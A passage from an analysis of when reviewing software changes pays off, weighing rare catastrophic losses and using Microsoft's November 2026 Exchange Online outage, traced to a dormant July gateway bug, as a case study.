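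### Rare, very large losses

The calculation changes if a few incidents are far more expensive than the rest. Suppose one unflagged change in a million leads to a loss of $100 million, perhaps by destroying customers' records. If reviewers catch half of such changes, each review prevents an average loss of $50. That is twice the cost of the reviewer's time, so the company should now review all 9,000 unflagged changes as well.

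The company can't tell from its own records whether this assumption is right. If it merges 9,000 unflagged changes a month, it would expect one such loss about every nine years. After three years without one, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 108,000 changes, which would make each review worth more than $460. It could also be one in 100 million, which would make each review worth 50 cents.

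A faster approach is to identify the changes that could do enormous damage, even if that damage is unlikely. If 90 of the 9,000 unflagged changes affect backups or the deletion of records, reading those takes 22.5 hours. A score that estimates only the chance of harm won't reliably find them, because a change can be very unlikely to fail and still be disastrous if it does. The Claude Code team's list of file paths that always need a person's approval works better, though such a list depends on someone recognising in advance where the worst damage could start.

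### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, was unavailable to most of its users for nearly 24 hours from 12 November 2026, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Teams and many other services also had problems. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes Microsoft as saying the fault was "not related to cyber or AI / agents".

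*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced the outage to a July update to its network gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as email. The update passed load testing and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a flaw that could make parts of a program compete for the same resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker ones.

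Three conditions set off the failure, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026). Maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, Teams traffic had moved onto the Exchange Online gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the service would normally have coped with all three at once. Because of the flaw, servers stopped responding, and their traffic moved to other servers, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

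Microsoft couldn't quickly roll back a change made several months earlier. Its engineers spent about 15 hours building and deploying a repair, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Staged release wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the flaw had no effect until load was high and capacity was low.

The July update would have counted as a success by most of the usual measures. It needed no immediate repair, so it wouldn't have raised the change fail rate. A study that followed each change for 90 days, as Kraishan's did, would have missed the outage, which happened later. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but within a week its final report attributed it to planned maintenance. Companies that label incidents by cause, including whether AI was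 involved, should expect to correct some labels later.

A human reviewer could have caught the flaw by asking how the new code would behave under heavy load on servers with more cores than the test machines. A specialist in this kind of programming might well have asked, but many competent reviewers wouldn't have. Running the load tests on Microsoft's newest servers would have caught the flaw more reliably, and would have checked every later update too.

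Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, reports that the outage also blocked chlorine alerts at a German theme park hotel, where chlorine then injured 15 guests. A software company that estimates L from its own repair bills and refunds would leave out such injuries, and might not even know that its service carried safety warnings.
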